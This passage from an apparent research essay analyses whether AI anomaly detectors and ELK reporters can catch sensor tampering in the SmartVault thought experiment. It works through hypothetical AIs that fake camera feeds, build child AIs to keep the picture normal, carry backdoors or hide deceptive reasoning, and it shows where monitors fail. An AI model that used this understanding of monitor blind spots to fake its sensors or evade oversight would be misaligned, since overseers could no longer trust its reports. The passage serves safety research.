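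The argument from correct prediction does show, however, that the predictor has to represent that the plan is entering the matrix. Its shortcut is reliable only if the sensors are under false control and will stay that way. If the owner asks whether anyone has tampered with the sensors, the translator should therefore answer "yes". Suppose a plan enters the matrix and then has a robot carry the diamond away in full view of the camera. A predictor that treated the camera as working would wrongly forecast a video of the robot.

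Shimi claims only that lazy predictors are possible and accurate, and that they need somewhat less computation than thorough ones, not that they are likely. The ELK report has a similar example, in which a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. After the tampering, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still undecided. The report uses this example to show how a *reporter* could save time by answering as soon as the owner's belief can be predicted. Shimi's lazy predictor similarly saves time by dropping whatever no longer affects the video.

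### A child AI that will keep the picture normal

In Shimi's next example, the predictor may not even know that tampering will happen. The plan is to build a child AI smarter than the predictor. The predictor cannot predict what the child will do, but it can predict that the video will look the same as if the AI had done nothing. Shimi compares this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where an ordinary player cannot predict Carlsen's moves but can safely predict that they will lose.

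A lazy predictor would stop modeling events in the vault once the child exists. It predicts that the video will show a diamond because it has computed that the child will keep the picture normal, either by guarding the diamond or by faking the video. It doesn't compute which, so it represents neither what happens to the diamond nor whether the video is faked. If the owner asks whether the AI is in the matrix, Shimi thinks the translator could plausibly answer "no", because the predictor has reused its ordinary model of the room and may have no variable for being in the matrix.

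The owner could still expose the plan by asking whether it builds a child AI that could tamper with the sensors. The predictor needs this fact, or something close to it, to justify its shortcut. But the owner began with a simple question about a diamond, then had to ask about the sensors, and now has to ask about child AIs. Shimi worries that other plans may require more questions, and that the owner may not think of them all.

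This is a serious problem for an owner who has to write the list of questions in advance. Still, there is something to find in both examples, because the predictor departs from its usual way of forecasting and some fact in its computation determines when it does so. On the night of the splice, the predictor made its usual forecast in its usual way, so there was no such fact to find.

One commenter replied to Shimi that an AI that doesn't know where the diamond is can't use that information to betray its owner. This is reassuring if the worry is that the AI itself will cheat and if all its parts share the same knowledge, though Shimi answered that a separate planner might cheat without the predictor knowing. The argument gives no reassurance about an outside thief, who can take the diamond whether or not the AI knows about the theft.

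### A feed that was false from the start

In Wentworth's last case, the thief puts up the screen before the first reading arrives, so no reading ever shows the thief entering or the real diamond. The screen imitates whatever would have happened in the real vault, so if the AI turns off a light, the light in the picture goes off too. Wentworth calls this "starting in the Matrix" and concludes that nobody can solve it even in principle, because any solution needs some real readings.

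A predictor that learned about vaults elsewhere will mistakenly represent a real diamond on a real pedestal and a working camera, as it did on the night of the splice. Its forecasts will be correct for every plan, because the thief has made the screen show what a working camera would be expected to show. Unlike the lazy predictor, it does not represent any fact about entering the matrix, so further questions could not reveal one.

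Small errors in the imitation might not reveal the fake to the predictor. Suppose the lights on the screen always go off a quarter of a second late. A predictor trained on real vaults might detect from the delay that something is wrong. One trained only on this feed would learn that lights in the vault are slow. It would predict the delay correctly, though nothing in its training would connect the delay with a screen.

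### The stopped clock

A right answer can rest on a wrong belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* discusses someone who looks at a clock at noon and sees that it reads noon, though it broke exactly twelve hours earlier. The person has a true belief and good reasons for it, yet most philosophers would deny that the person knows the time. Bertrand Russell, in *My Philosophical Development*, describes the clock as one that has stopped "but which I believe to be going".

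This person need not have known that the clock had stopped, since someone who thought the clock was running would have given the same answer. It is therefore a mistake to infer that the person knew because a stopped clock no longer tracks the time and the person still got the time right. The argument from correct prediction contains the same mistake when it is applied to the splice.

Nicholas Griffin recalls an older example of Russell's that fits the vault even better. In 1912, a man believes that the late prime minister's last name begins with B. He is right, because the late prime minister was Campbell-Bannerman, but he thinks it was Balfour. Either name would give him a B, so getting the letter right doesn't show that he has the right man in mind. Likewise, a video of the diamond can look the same whether the diamond is safe or has been stolen and the video convincingly faked.

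The person with the clock was right by luck, which suggests a repair to the argument. Perhaps a predictor must know about the tampering to get the video right *reliably*. Many philosophers place a similar condition on knowledge, called safety: a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. The person with the clock fails this test because they would have formed a false belief if they had looked a few minutes earlier or later.

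If a careful thief checks the recording against the weather and copies every flaw in the diamond, the forecast of the video could not easily have turned out wrong. The predictor would be reliably right about the video and still have no information about the splice, so even reliable prediction doesn't require knowing that the video is faked.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Robert Nozick with an older test, under which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. A predictor that represents the camera as working fails this test, because it would represent the camera the same way if a thief this careful had tampered with it. It fails even when the camera is in fact working.

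### When the argument is sound

The argument works only if the tampering changes the video. Christiano and colleagues come close to this requirement in their rules for judging proposals, where they write that a model most likely knows its answer is wrong when it correctly predicts an event's observable consequences while denying that the event happened. A theft hidden behind a perfect copy of the expected video has no observable consequences for the model to predict. Their criteria for knowledge also require that the fact matter to the loss, but their short argument from the correct forecast omits this requirement.

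The argument is sound when the faked video differs from what the predictor would have forecast if it had treated the camera as working, and the predictor gets this difference right other than by chance. The predictor must then represent some fact that explains the difference. With the photograph in front of the lens, that fact is the tampering itself. With the child AI, it may be only that something clever will keep the picture normal. If such a broader fact would have produced the same forecast, the argument does not show that the predictor represents the tampering.

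## Why a detector that reads only the model misses tampering the model does not represent

On the night of the cable splice, the predictor's forecast and activations would have been the same without the thief. A detector whose only evidence is those activations must therefore give the same verdict whether or not there was a thief. If the detector is randomized, the probability of each verdict is the same in both cases. Stating this in terms of information extends it to every detector of this kind and shows which assumptions the argument needs.

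### How information about the tampering reaches a detector

As before, T is whether tampering occurs on a given run, X is everything the model receives, and H is its activations. Let D be the detector's verdict, either "flag" or "pass". The mutual information I(A;B) is how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A on average, measured in bits. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent, meaning that learning one does not change the odds of the other.

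Events outside the building affect the model only through X. The model computes H from X, and the detector computes D from H. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then gives

I(T;D) ≤ I(T;H) ≤ I(T;X).

To prove the right-hand inequality, we can count what X and H together reveal about T in two ways, starting with X or starting with H:

I(T;X) + I(T;H | X) = I(T;H) + I(T;X | H)

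The term I(T;H | X) is the information H adds about T when X is already known. It is zero because H is calculated entirely from X. The last term cannot be negative, so I(T;H) cannot exceed I(T;X). The same steps, with H in place of X and D in place of H, prove the left-hand inequality.

If the tampering is independent of X, then I(T;X) is zero, and so are the other two quantities. For the flicker that the predictor averaged away, I(T;X) is positive but I(T;H) is zero, so the detector does no better. Trying a different layer doesn't help. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) applies the theorem to a network layer by layer and proves that information about the objects in a scene never increases from the input onwards. *Information mechanics* (2026) derives the same limit for any system that learns about hidden causes through its observations.

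A probe can fail on a model's input and succeed on its inner layers even when the input contains the information, because the input may hold it in a form the probe cannot use. Ghorbani (2026) examined one such case in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*. A simple linear probe could not tell physically plausible videos from implausible ones when it read the compressed video that goes into a video model, although earlier researchers had succeeded with the model's internal states. Ghorbani then used a fixed operation to measure how much each small region of the same input changes from frame to frame. A linear readout of the result picked the plausible video from a pair 78% of the time, so the input had contained the information.

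Processing can therefore make information easier to extract, which is a good reason to read activations rather than raw inputs. But if X is independent of the tampering, no readout of any layer does better than a guess made without the model. A probe that performs at chance doesn't prove that X is independent of the tampering, since the probe may be too weak.

More computing power and more data don't help either. *SIFT* (2026) proves a similar result for detectors that judge a language model's reasoning from its responses to a set of tests. If two mechanisms produce the same responses to every test, neither a larger detector nor more data from those tests can tell them apart. *SIFT* suggests using richer evidence, such as the model's internal states. On the night of the splice, the internal states are the same in both cases, so the richer evidence has to come from outside the model.

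A detector may also experiment on the model, for example by rerunning it with slightly changed weights or with part of the plan deleted. This can reveal things about X that the original activations don't show. If the detector altered the averaging step, some of the flicker might get through. But every run still starts from X, so I(T;D) cannot exceed I(T;X).

The argument depends on the tampering and the activations being connected only through X. If the thief also altered the model's weights or interfered with the computer, the activations could change by another route. An AI that decided at random to tamper would break the assumption too, because the decision would appear in H without having been in X. A random decision doesn't cause this problem in the SmartVault, because the predictor receives the plan as an input. X must also include anything the model remembers from earlier nights or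 looks up while it runs, such as footage from a second camera.

### Before and after the fake arrives

In foresight, the planner needs a verdict before it acts, so X ends before the fake begins. ARC has this setting in mind, and Mark Xu told Filan that the aim is to look for anomalies in the AI's prediction, not in the sensor readings that arrive after it acts. The quality of the fake then makes no difference, so a recording in which the wall clock runs backwards is no easier to detect beforehand than a perfect one. Only the warning signs matter, such as a scouting visit, a test of the splice, or a plan that will itself cause the tampering.

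In hindsight, X includes the video from the cable, so the thief has to do more to stay hidden. Given everything else the model receives, the videos on tampered nights must have the same distribution as those on nights without tampering. The recording from a dry night fails this requirement when the microphone picks up rain.

Even if fake videos perfectly imitate undisturbed nights, a video of the diamond is very weak evidence of tampering, because genuine videos occasionally show a theft. Suppose that in 10,000 nights thieves fake the video on 10 and take the diamond in full view on another 5. Every video of an empty pedestal is then genuine, so the 10 fakes are among the 9,995 videos that show the diamond. A video of the diamond therefore has a 10 in 9,995 chance of being fake, compared with 10 in 10,000 for a video chosen at random. This difference is too small for anyone to use.

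Xu gave Filan an example that shows why ARC wants to read the AI. An AI has killed everyone except one person, who sits in a box with access to every sensor humans ever made. This person cannot tell that the others are dead, because the AI has hacked all the sensors. Xu hopes that reading the AI would reveal the deaths, since its reasoning would have involved killing people. But if an outsider fakes the sensors and the AI has no other source of information, the AI cannot tell what happened either.

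### Ten tampered runs in ten thousand

Suppose a company runs its predictor 10,000 times. In 10 of these runs, outsiders tamper with the camera feed. They choose the runs independently of the predictor's inputs, and their feed is identical to the honest one.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are tampered. A detector that flags half of the tampered runs must, on average, also flag half of the clean ones, because its evidence has the same distribution in both. It therefore flags 5 tampered runs and 4,995 clean ones, so the chance that a flagged run is tampered is 0.1%, the same as before the detector ran. With a stricter threshold that flags only 1% of runs, it flags 0.1 tampered runs and 99.9 clean ones on average, and the chance is still 0.1%.

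A small test can hide this result. A detector that flags each run by coin toss will catch at least eight of the ten tampered runs about 5% of the time. Someone who counted only the catches and ignored the thousands of false alarms might think the detector worked.

Now suppose the 10 tampered runs are those in which the planner decided to put a photograph in front of the lens. The predictor's computation differs on these runs, so a detector can treat them differently. If it flags 9 of the 10, along with 1% of the clean runs, the owner gets about 109 alarms, of which 9 are real. The chance that a flagged run is tampered rises from 0.1% to about 8%. The detector now provides about 0.0055 bits per run about the tampering, slightly less than half of the 0.0114 bits a perfect detector would provide.

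Existing detectors can do very well when the model's computation changes. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested the detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a particular trigger in the input. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and records how the loss on each trusted example varies across the copies. It does the same for a new input, using the model's own answer in place of the unknown correct one. If the model handles the new input in its usual way, the loss on that input should rise and fall with the losses on the trusted examples. A weak correlation suggests that the output depends on a mechanism that the trusted examples don't use.

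Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor should depend mostly on changes to the weights that barely affect the trusted examples, because it has to leave the model's normal performance intact. In language models, their detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 across several kinds of backdoor. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The detector still worked when attackers had trained the model to disguise its activations.

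Unlike a backdoor trigger, the splice adds nothing to X for the model to respond to. The losses on the night of the splice therefore rise and fall with those of the trusted examples, as they do on any other night. Over the 10,000 runs in the first example, this detector would have an AUROC of 0.5.

### A search for explanations that fail

The argument also applies to mechanistic anomaly detection, even though this method tests the reason for a forecast instead of looking for a sign of tampering. The algorithm that Paul Christiano sketched for the Alignment Research Center shows why.

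Christiano starts with a simple case in which a safe-looking forecast can arise for several separate reasons. The overseers don't know which reasons are bad, but they have prepared the trusted set carefully enough to believe that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of its safe-looking forecasts. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of those forecasts. On a new input, the algorithm finds the plausibly good set that explains the least of the new forecast. If that set explains little or nothing, the algorithm treats the forecast as suspicious.

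Suppose the predictor has three reasons to forecast a safe-looking diamond:

| Reason in the predictor's computation | Share of safe-looking forecasts on the trusted set |
|---|---|
| A: the diamond stays put and the camera works | 97% |
| B: a cleaner lifts the diamond and puts it back | 2.99% |
| C: a picture of the diamond covers the lens | 0.01% |

The owner sets ε at 0.1%. Only {A, B} and {A, B, C} account for at least 99.9% of the trusted forecasts. When the planner proposes the photograph, the forecast comes from C. {A, B} accounts for none of it, so the algorithm flags the plan, although nobody had labeled C as bad. The algorithm would also flag a forecast that came from some new reason, since neither set would account for it.

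On the night of the splice, the forecast comes from A. Both plausibly good sets contain A and explain the forecast completely, so the algorithm passes it. The algorithm misses the splice because it searches for reasons behind the forecast, and the splice explains only why the video shows a diamond.

Changing ε doesn't help. At 4%, the set {A} becomes plausibly good by itself, and the algorithm starts to flag the nights when the cleaner comes. The algorithm can flag the splice only if a set without A is plausibly good. The largest set without A is {B, C}, which accounts for 3% of the trusted forecasts and qualifies only if ε is at least 97%. The algorithm would then flag every ordinary night as well.

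Real explanations don't divide so neatly, so Christiano proposes the same search over sub-explanations, which keep some of the mechanisms in the full explanation and ignore the others. Choosing a sub-explanation has to resemble choosing terms from a sum. If a sub-explanation could pick out individual cases as good or bad, the test would be useless. Even with this restriction, the test will raise some false alarms. If a billion equally important mechanisms keep the diamond in view and ε is one in a billion, a sub-explanation can leave out any one of them, and a harmless forecast that relies on that mechanism looks suspicious. Such an alarm is no more likely on the night of a splice than on any other night. However ARC eventually defines an explanation, the result of the search depends only on the input, the weights, the trusted set and ε.

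#### Adding a second sensor

The basic algorithm can also flag a clever new defence of the diamond, because that too is an unusual reason for the diamond to appear safe. Christiano's possible remedy uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Xu described a simple version to Filan, in which a robber is coming and the AI can pull five levers at a cost of $1 each. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes the first sensor report a diamond, and the fifth does the same to the second sensor. Faking both readings is therefore cheaper than building the wall.

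In training, the two readings agree because they have a common cause, the diamond. Any sub-explanation that covers 99.9% of this behaviour must include that connection, but it can leave out the rare case in which two separate faults coincide. The algorithm looks for a sub-explanation that accounts for each reading on the new input without accounting for their agreement. It finds one if the AI pulls levers four and five, but none exists if the AI builds the wall, because the diamond is there and accounts for both readings and their agreement.

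Suppose an outsider fakes both sensors without touching a lever, on a night when the predictor predicts no robber. In the predictor's model, the diamond is still there and causes both readings. The sensors therefore agree for the normal reason within the model, and the algorithm accepts the forecast.

A related proposal can fail when outsiders try to tamper, even if the predictor represents them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the second post in David Matolcsi's critique of ARC, describes deleting parts of the AI's plan and checking whether the predicted cameras then contradict each other. Half-finished tampering should leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. Half of an honest defence might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. However, if the AI is protecting the cameras from a robber who is trying to fake them, deleting half of its plan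 lets the robber get to half of the cameras, so the honest plan looks like tampering. Matolcsi reports that ARC has no solution to this yet.

The method makes the opposite mistake with the splice. The predictor doesn't account for anyone touching the cameras, so it predicts that the cameras will agree no matter which part of the plan is missing.

### A theorem and a hope

It is easy to confuse two claims about detectors that read a model's activations:

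- If the detector does better than chance, the model's computation carries information about the tampering.
- If the model knows about the tampering, the detector will fire.

A detector that reads only a model's activations H can do better than chance only if H carries information about the tampering T. If the detector's verdict D does better than chance, I(T;D) is positive, so I(T;H) must be positive too by the data-processing inequality. This holds for any method of reading the activations.

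The detector may not fire even if the activations carry information about the tampering. Some function of the activations would then detect tampering better than chance, but nobody may be able to find or compute it. Mike Winer's overview of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) research mentions an extreme case, based on most cryptographers' belief that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an efficient observer learns nothing from its code beyond what it does with its inputs. A network scrambled in this way could represent tampering without leaving anything for an efficient detector to find. ARC's answer is to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

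The primality tests discussed earlier raise the same worry, even though nobody is deliberately hiding anything. If no efficient algorithm can tell a forecast of a real diamond from a forecast of a fake, ARC notes that rewarding a reporter for honest answers won't work either, because training cannot find an algorithm that doesn't exist. In the 2023 interview with Filan, Xu thought ARC's work on anomaly detection would most likely produce nothing. Practical results are mixed even when the model has the relevant information. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports detectors that separate normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but not reliably.

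A detector that fired whenever the predictor represented tampering would still miss the splice that night. It would be working correctly, because the predictor did not represent the splice.

### The reason in the model and the reason in the world

In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) account of mechanistic anomaly detection, Ramana Kumar identified the gap that the splice exploits. Kumar distinguished two explanations of why the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond on trusted examples. The first, ɸ, is that there is a diamond in the vault, the cameras work, and the predictor is good at its job. The second, π, describes how the predictor's weights turn its inputs into that forecast. Both are true on the trusted set, but ARC's method checks only π. Kumar worried that π might still hold on some new input where ɸ did not.

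Christiano replied that ɸ is not the kind of explanation ARC means. A heuristic argument has to follow the computation and show which activations correlate and why, so asserting that the predictor works is not enough. It also doesn't matter if *some* explanation covers both the trusted examples and the tampering, because the algorithm needs only one sub-explanation that covers the trusted examples and fails on the new input. Christiano doubted that Kumar's case was possible. He asked what would be happening in the world to make the diamond appear undisturbed, and what kind of circuit in the predictor could cover both that event and the ordinary one.

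In the splice case, a thief is feeding a recording into the cable, which people can easily describe. The predictor still uses its ordinary circuit, which represents a diamond on a pedestal and a working camera. On this night ɸ is false, while π and every sub-explanation that covers the trusted examples still hold. A predictor with no information about the thief is enough to produce this gap, even without the alien concepts that worried Kumar.

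Christiano's method does better with another example from the same discussion. Vikrant Varma suggested a model whose deceptive reasoning already affects its behaviour on the trusted set, which would make the deception part of π. Christiano imagined that such a model computes whether to tell the truth, and that in training the result is always yes. A sub-explanation can replace this result with a constant "yes" and still explain all of the training behaviour. If the result is ever no, the sub-explanation fails and the algorithm flags the output. On the night of the splice, however, no step of the computation gives an unusual result, so no such sub-explanation fails and the algorithm does not flag the output.

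The splice doesn't settle Kumar's other objection, that the approach is true by definition and therefore unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that represents the diamond as unsafe. The predictor doesn't do this on the night of the splice, so the case lies outside what ARC claims to detect.

Part of Christiano's answer to that objection does not use the word "know". Researchers could look for a plausible case in which training produces a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors, but no heuristic argument distinguishes the tampering from the model's normal behaviour. If ARC's methods ever work, researchers could also test them directly on backdoors and sensor tampering. Christiano compared the difficulty to judging the third step of a plan before knowing how the first turned out.

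These replies are convincing, since any of the tests could count against ARC. But backdoors and plans to tamper both involve a change in the model's computation, so a detector could pass all the tests of this kind and still miss every splice.

### Imperfect fakes, parked vans and extra alarms

Few thieves can fake a video perfectly, and the flaws might raise a good video model's prediction error. Ghorbani cites work by Garrido and colleagues (2025), who tested video models on physically impossible events. Models that predict hidden parts of a video in a learned representation had higher prediction error on these events, while models that predict pixels were closer to chance at telling them from possible ones. A model that predicts in a learned representation might well detect that a reflection in the recording never moves.

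When that happens, X carries information about the tampering that the detector can use. How much this helps depends on the quality of the fake. Let δ be the largest difference that any test could find between how often it gives a certain result on tampered inputs and on clean ones. The share of tampered runs that a detector flags can exceed the share of clean runs it flags by at most δ. If the fakes are good enough that δ is 0.1, and the owner tolerates false alarms on 1% of clean runs, the detector can flag at most 11% of the tampered runs. Among the 10,000 runs, it will catch about one of the ten thefts and raise about 100 false alarms. A flagged run now has about a 1.1% chance of being a theft, eleven times the chance for a run picked at random. In foresight, the detector gains nothing from the thief's mistakes, because the model hasn't seen the video yet.

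An internal detector can also catch tampering that the model does not represent. Suppose the thieves tend to park a van outside, in view of another camera. The van is present in 8 of the 10 tampered runs and 5% of the clean ones. The predictor represents the van because it moves and casts shadows, but does not represent its connection to theft. A probe that detects the van from the activations would flag 8 tampered runs and about 500 clean ones, which raises the probability of tampering in a flagged run to about 1.6%.

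An internal detector can therefore catch tampering that the model does not represent, if the tampering correlates with something the model does compute, such as the presence of the thieves' van. But someone has to discover that vans matter, either from labelled examples of past thefts or by a good guess. A detector that relies on the van could also fail if the thieves park elsewhere. A test of the reasons for the model's prediction would ignore the van, because the van has no effect on whether the model predicts a safe diamond.

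Finally, the owner could flag more runs. Xu described to Filan a cautious policy of flagging every mechanism that didn't occur in training, inspecting the case, and adding the mechanism to an approved list if it is harmless. With a million trusted examples and new ones from the same source, Xu expected a false alarm only about once in a million runs. False alarms become more common when the world changes. An AI trained before 2024 would set off the alarm the first time it saw a date in that year. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi expects an alarm whenever a robber brings a slightly different type of drill.

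The extra alarms respond to something new in X, so they are no more common on nights with a splice than on other nights. A general suspicion of tampering that is equally strong on every run doesn't help the owner choose which runs to inspect either. Flagging all 10,000 runs would catch all ten thefts only if someone could inspect every run. If the inspectors have time for 100, they will find 0.1 thefts on average, whether they follow the detector or choose runs at random. After a theft, anyone who walks into the vault will see the empty pedestal, however the run was chosen.

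## Knowing that tampering is possible without knowing when it happens

A predictor could represent a kind of tampering in general without representing that it is happening now. For example, it might have learned from news reports of robberies in its training data that thieves sometimes play recordings to a security monitor, yet still miss tonight's cable splice because nothing in its computation connects the two.

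A predictor without such training might have no concept of a faked feed. It would treat every video as a view of the room, and a direct translator asked about fakes would have nothing to translate. The predictor that read the news might have a *constant suspicion*, assigning a probability of 0.1% to "something is faking the feed" every night, whatever the readings show. Or it might have a *varying suspicion*. Suppose contractors work in the cable duct on 2% of nights, and thieves tend to pose as contractors. The predictor could assign a probability of 4% on those nights and about 0.02% on the others, which still averages 0.1%.

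If thieves do fake the feed on one night in a thousand, the constant suspicion is accurate but useless to a detector. A probe that reads it gets 0.1% every night, so an alarm set below that figure always goes off and one set above it never does. The splice is still unrepresented by the earlier definition, because the number is the same on nights with or without a splice. A probe that reads the varying suspicion can catch 80% of the splices by flagging the contractors' nights, which are 2% of all nights. The variation has to follow real evidence, because a suspicion that rose every Monday for no reason would be no better than a constant one.

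Training on video alone would not teach a predictor the right constant probability of tampering, because perfect fakes leave its loss the same whatever probability it uses. The probability has to come from something else, such as records of thefts that people discovered later. An owner who reads it off the activations should check it against those records.

### When an inspection is worth its cost

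The owner can still use the constant suspicion to decide what precautions to take. Suppose sending a guard to check the vault costs $200, and a guard who arrives during a theft saves the diamond 80% of the time. If the chance of tampering is fixed at 0.1%, an inspection saves 0.08% of the diamond's value on average, so it breaks even when the diamond is worth $250,000. For a $1,000,000 diamond, an inspection saves $800 on average and the owner should send the guard every night, but for a $100,000 diamond it saves only $80 and the owner should not send the guard at all.

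The table gives the average gain per night, after paying the guard, compared with never inspecting.

| Value of the diamond | Inspect every night | Inspect only when contractors are in the duct |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | −$120 | $60 |
| $1,000,000 | $600 | $636 |

If the suspicion didn't vary, inspecting the cheaper diamond would never be worthwhile. For the expensive one, the variation adds just $36 a night, because the owner already had good reason to inspect every time. A predictor with no concept of a faked feed would give the owner no reason to inspect any diamond, whatever its value.

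Suspecting tampering equally every night can also change which plan is best. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each night that a thief fakes the camera feed and tries to steal a $1,000,000 diamond. The thief always succeeds if the diamond is on an open pedestal, but only half the time if it is in a locked case. The case then saves an average of $500 a night, even though the owner has no idea when the thief will come. The planner's ranking would not reflect this benefit, because it is based on predicted videos and both plans lead to a good one, so the owner has to add the precaution.

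### An adversary whose moves the AI cannot work out

Christiano and colleagues consider a similar kind of general knowledge in an appendix to the ELK report, though the attack is subtler than a faked video. Someone who wants more paperclips in the world picks a ten-second advertisement so cleverly that a person who watches it decides, five years later, to devote their time to making paperclips. The viewer can review every step of their thinking and find nothing wrong, so asking the AI whether anything bad happened doesn't help.

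The proposed defence is to compare possible futures. Beforehand, the person would not have cared which of many advertisements they saw. In almost all of the resulting futures they have no interest in paperclips, so the one future in which they want paperclips is suspicious, even if nobody understands how the advertisement worked.

To defend against an outsider this way, the AI has to consider what else the outsider might have done. An AI that is "completely oblivious to the possibility of an adversary" cannot do this, and Christiano and colleagues accept that it will not protect anyone. They think the most likely case may be an AI that can reason abstractly about an adversary and its goals without working out any of the specific actions the adversary considered. They hope that whatever abstract reasoning lets the AI predict the outcome will also let it estimate what would otherwise have happened,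 which they call plausible but far from certain.

In the vault, this kind of abstract reasoning would keep the predictor from treating a normal-looking video as evidence that the feed is genuine. The predictor may be unable to model how a thief would get at the feed, but it can infer that a competent thief would choose footage in which nothing looks wrong. Its estimate of the probability of tampering therefore stays the same when the video looks normal. Comparing possible futures doesn't help, because that method needs an outcome that stands out from the others, as the enthusiasm for paperclips does, and the thief at the cable chose a recording that looks like almost every other night.

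### "It just happened by chance"

The ELK report calls its limited target narrow elicitation. The reporter need not explain ideas that are new to people, such as the machines in Bob's brain. Suppose someone has kidnapped a man and put a double in front of the camera, using technology that nobody watching could understand. Christiano and colleagues would let the reporter say "it just happened by chance" when asked why he looks the same as yesterday, as long as the reporter doesn't give the ordinary explanation that people don't change much in a day.

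They acknowledge that such answers do not distinguish noise in the environment from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. But such an answer can still be enough for the owner of a vault to reject a plan. If the predictor has computed that a photograph will cover the lens, "the picture shows a diamond by chance" is a poor description of the photograph, but the owner can infer from it that the picture doesn't come from a diamond on the pedestal.

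Sometimes chance is the complete explanation. The Alignment Research Center suggests an experiment with a program that draws shapes from a string of 10,000 bits and a detector that looks for a square near the middle of the image. The detector usually fires because the bits encode a square, but occasionally it fires because four separate lines land in roughly the right places. In that case, "by chance" is a correct and informative answer, because the computation contains four lines and no square.

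A truthful reporter would never give this answer on the night of the splice. The predictor computes that the diamond is on the pedestal, so the reporter gives the ordinary explanation. If the owner asks about fakes, and the predictor assigns them the same probability every night, the reporter can say only that there is a 0.1% chance of one. The owner would hear the same reply every night, and it leaves the ordinary explanation 99.9% likely. The word "chance" is useful to the owner when it replaces an explanation that the predictor has ruled out, but here the predictor hasn't ruled out any.

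### Unawareness

Economists have a theory of people who have no concept of some event. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, separates a lack of information, where someone doesn't know which event occurred, from a lack of conception, where the event may never have crossed their mind. The standard way to model knowledge is to list all the possible states of the world and treat an event as the set of states in which it happens. A person knows an event if it happens in every state they consider possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that such a model has no room for unawareness if it meets three conditions:

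- **Plausibility:** someone unaware of an event doesn't know that it happened, and doesn't know that they don't know.
- **KU introspection:** nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular event.
- **AU introspection:** someone unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Let Ω be the set of all states, K(E) the states in which the person knows E, U(E) the states in which they are unaware of it, and ¬ the complement of a set. Then

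U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω).

The first step is AU introspection, and the second applies plausibility to the event U(E). By KU introspection K(U(E)) is empty, so its complement is Ω. Anyone unaware of E therefore fails to know Ω, which is true in every state. But standard models also assume *necessitation*, that people know whatever is true in every state. ¬K(Ω) is then empty, so U(E) is empty and nobody is ever unaware of anything. If we instead assume that people know whatever follows from what they know, a person unaware of one event would know nothing, because Ω follows from everything.

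The proof also depends on two assumptions about how the model describes the world. Every state is a real possibility in which each statement is either true or false, and whether a person knows a statement depends only on the states in which it is true, not on its wording. Dekel and colleagues suggest dropping the first assumption. If someone has never thought of a spliced cable, "the cable is spliced" should be neither true nor false in the states they imagine.

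KU introspection allows general suspicion. Dekel and colleagues find it quite plausible that a person knows there is *something* they are unaware of, and object only to the person knowing which event it is. They illustrate the absurdity with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog would have barked at a human intruder and a cat would have howled at a dog. Neither animal makes a sound, but Watson misses what the silence means and still thinks an intruder possible. In a standard model he seems unaware of the human intruder, yet the model also implies that he is aware of being unaware of that specific event.

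Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the proof but reject the conclusion that standard state-space models preclude unawareness. They argue that the three conditions are reasonable in states that represent real situations, but that nothing justifies imposing them in states included only to describe what somebody considers possible. They construct a standard model with three states in which necessitation holds everywhere, the three conditions hold in the real state, and the person in that state is unaware of an event.

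Fritz and Lederman also prove a new impossibility result, whose assumptions need to hold only in the real state. Suppose that anyone aware of "not *p*" is aware of *p*, and anyone aware of "*p* and *q*" is aware of both. In a standard model, an event is the same set of states as that event combined with a tautology, so anyone aware of an event is also aware of the tautology, and therefore of its negation, a contradiction. The contradiction is the same set as the contradiction combined with any event, so a person aware of one thing is aware of everything. Fritz and Lederman distinguish between attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it, and they doubt the assumption about "and" for some kinds of awareness.

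The predictor that learned about camera fraud from the news has the concept but may not be using it. Asking whether a recording is playing might prompt it to do so, which could help it detect tampering if its input contained a clue it had overlooked. Without such a clue, the most it could provide is the 0.1% figure.

Other replies change the model. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) allows several state spaces, some less detailed than others. In an example from Schipper, the owner of a firm worth $100 a share has thought of a lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, and a buyer has thought of an innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the other's event, so each reasons in a smaller space than the economist who describes them both. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) keeps the standard space and revises necessitation.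 The argument that internal detectors miss the splice works under any of these approaches, because the tampering variable T is part of how the predictor's owner describes the world, and the argument doesn't require the predictor to have a concept of it.

General suspicion has a formal theory too. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds "none of the above" to the list of possible outcomes. If each of two medicines can succeed, fail or have an effect that nobody foresaw, a patient can fully describe only four of the nine possible combinations. The patient still assigns a probability and a utility to the other five, and one who fears the unknown will act more prudently. Discoveries can shrink this sense of ignorance, as when explorers filled in the map of the Earth, or enlarge it, as when the discovery of DNA's structure raised new questions. Likewise, an owner who discovers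 a past splice might reasonably raise the 0.1% for every later night.

### The catch-all hypothesis

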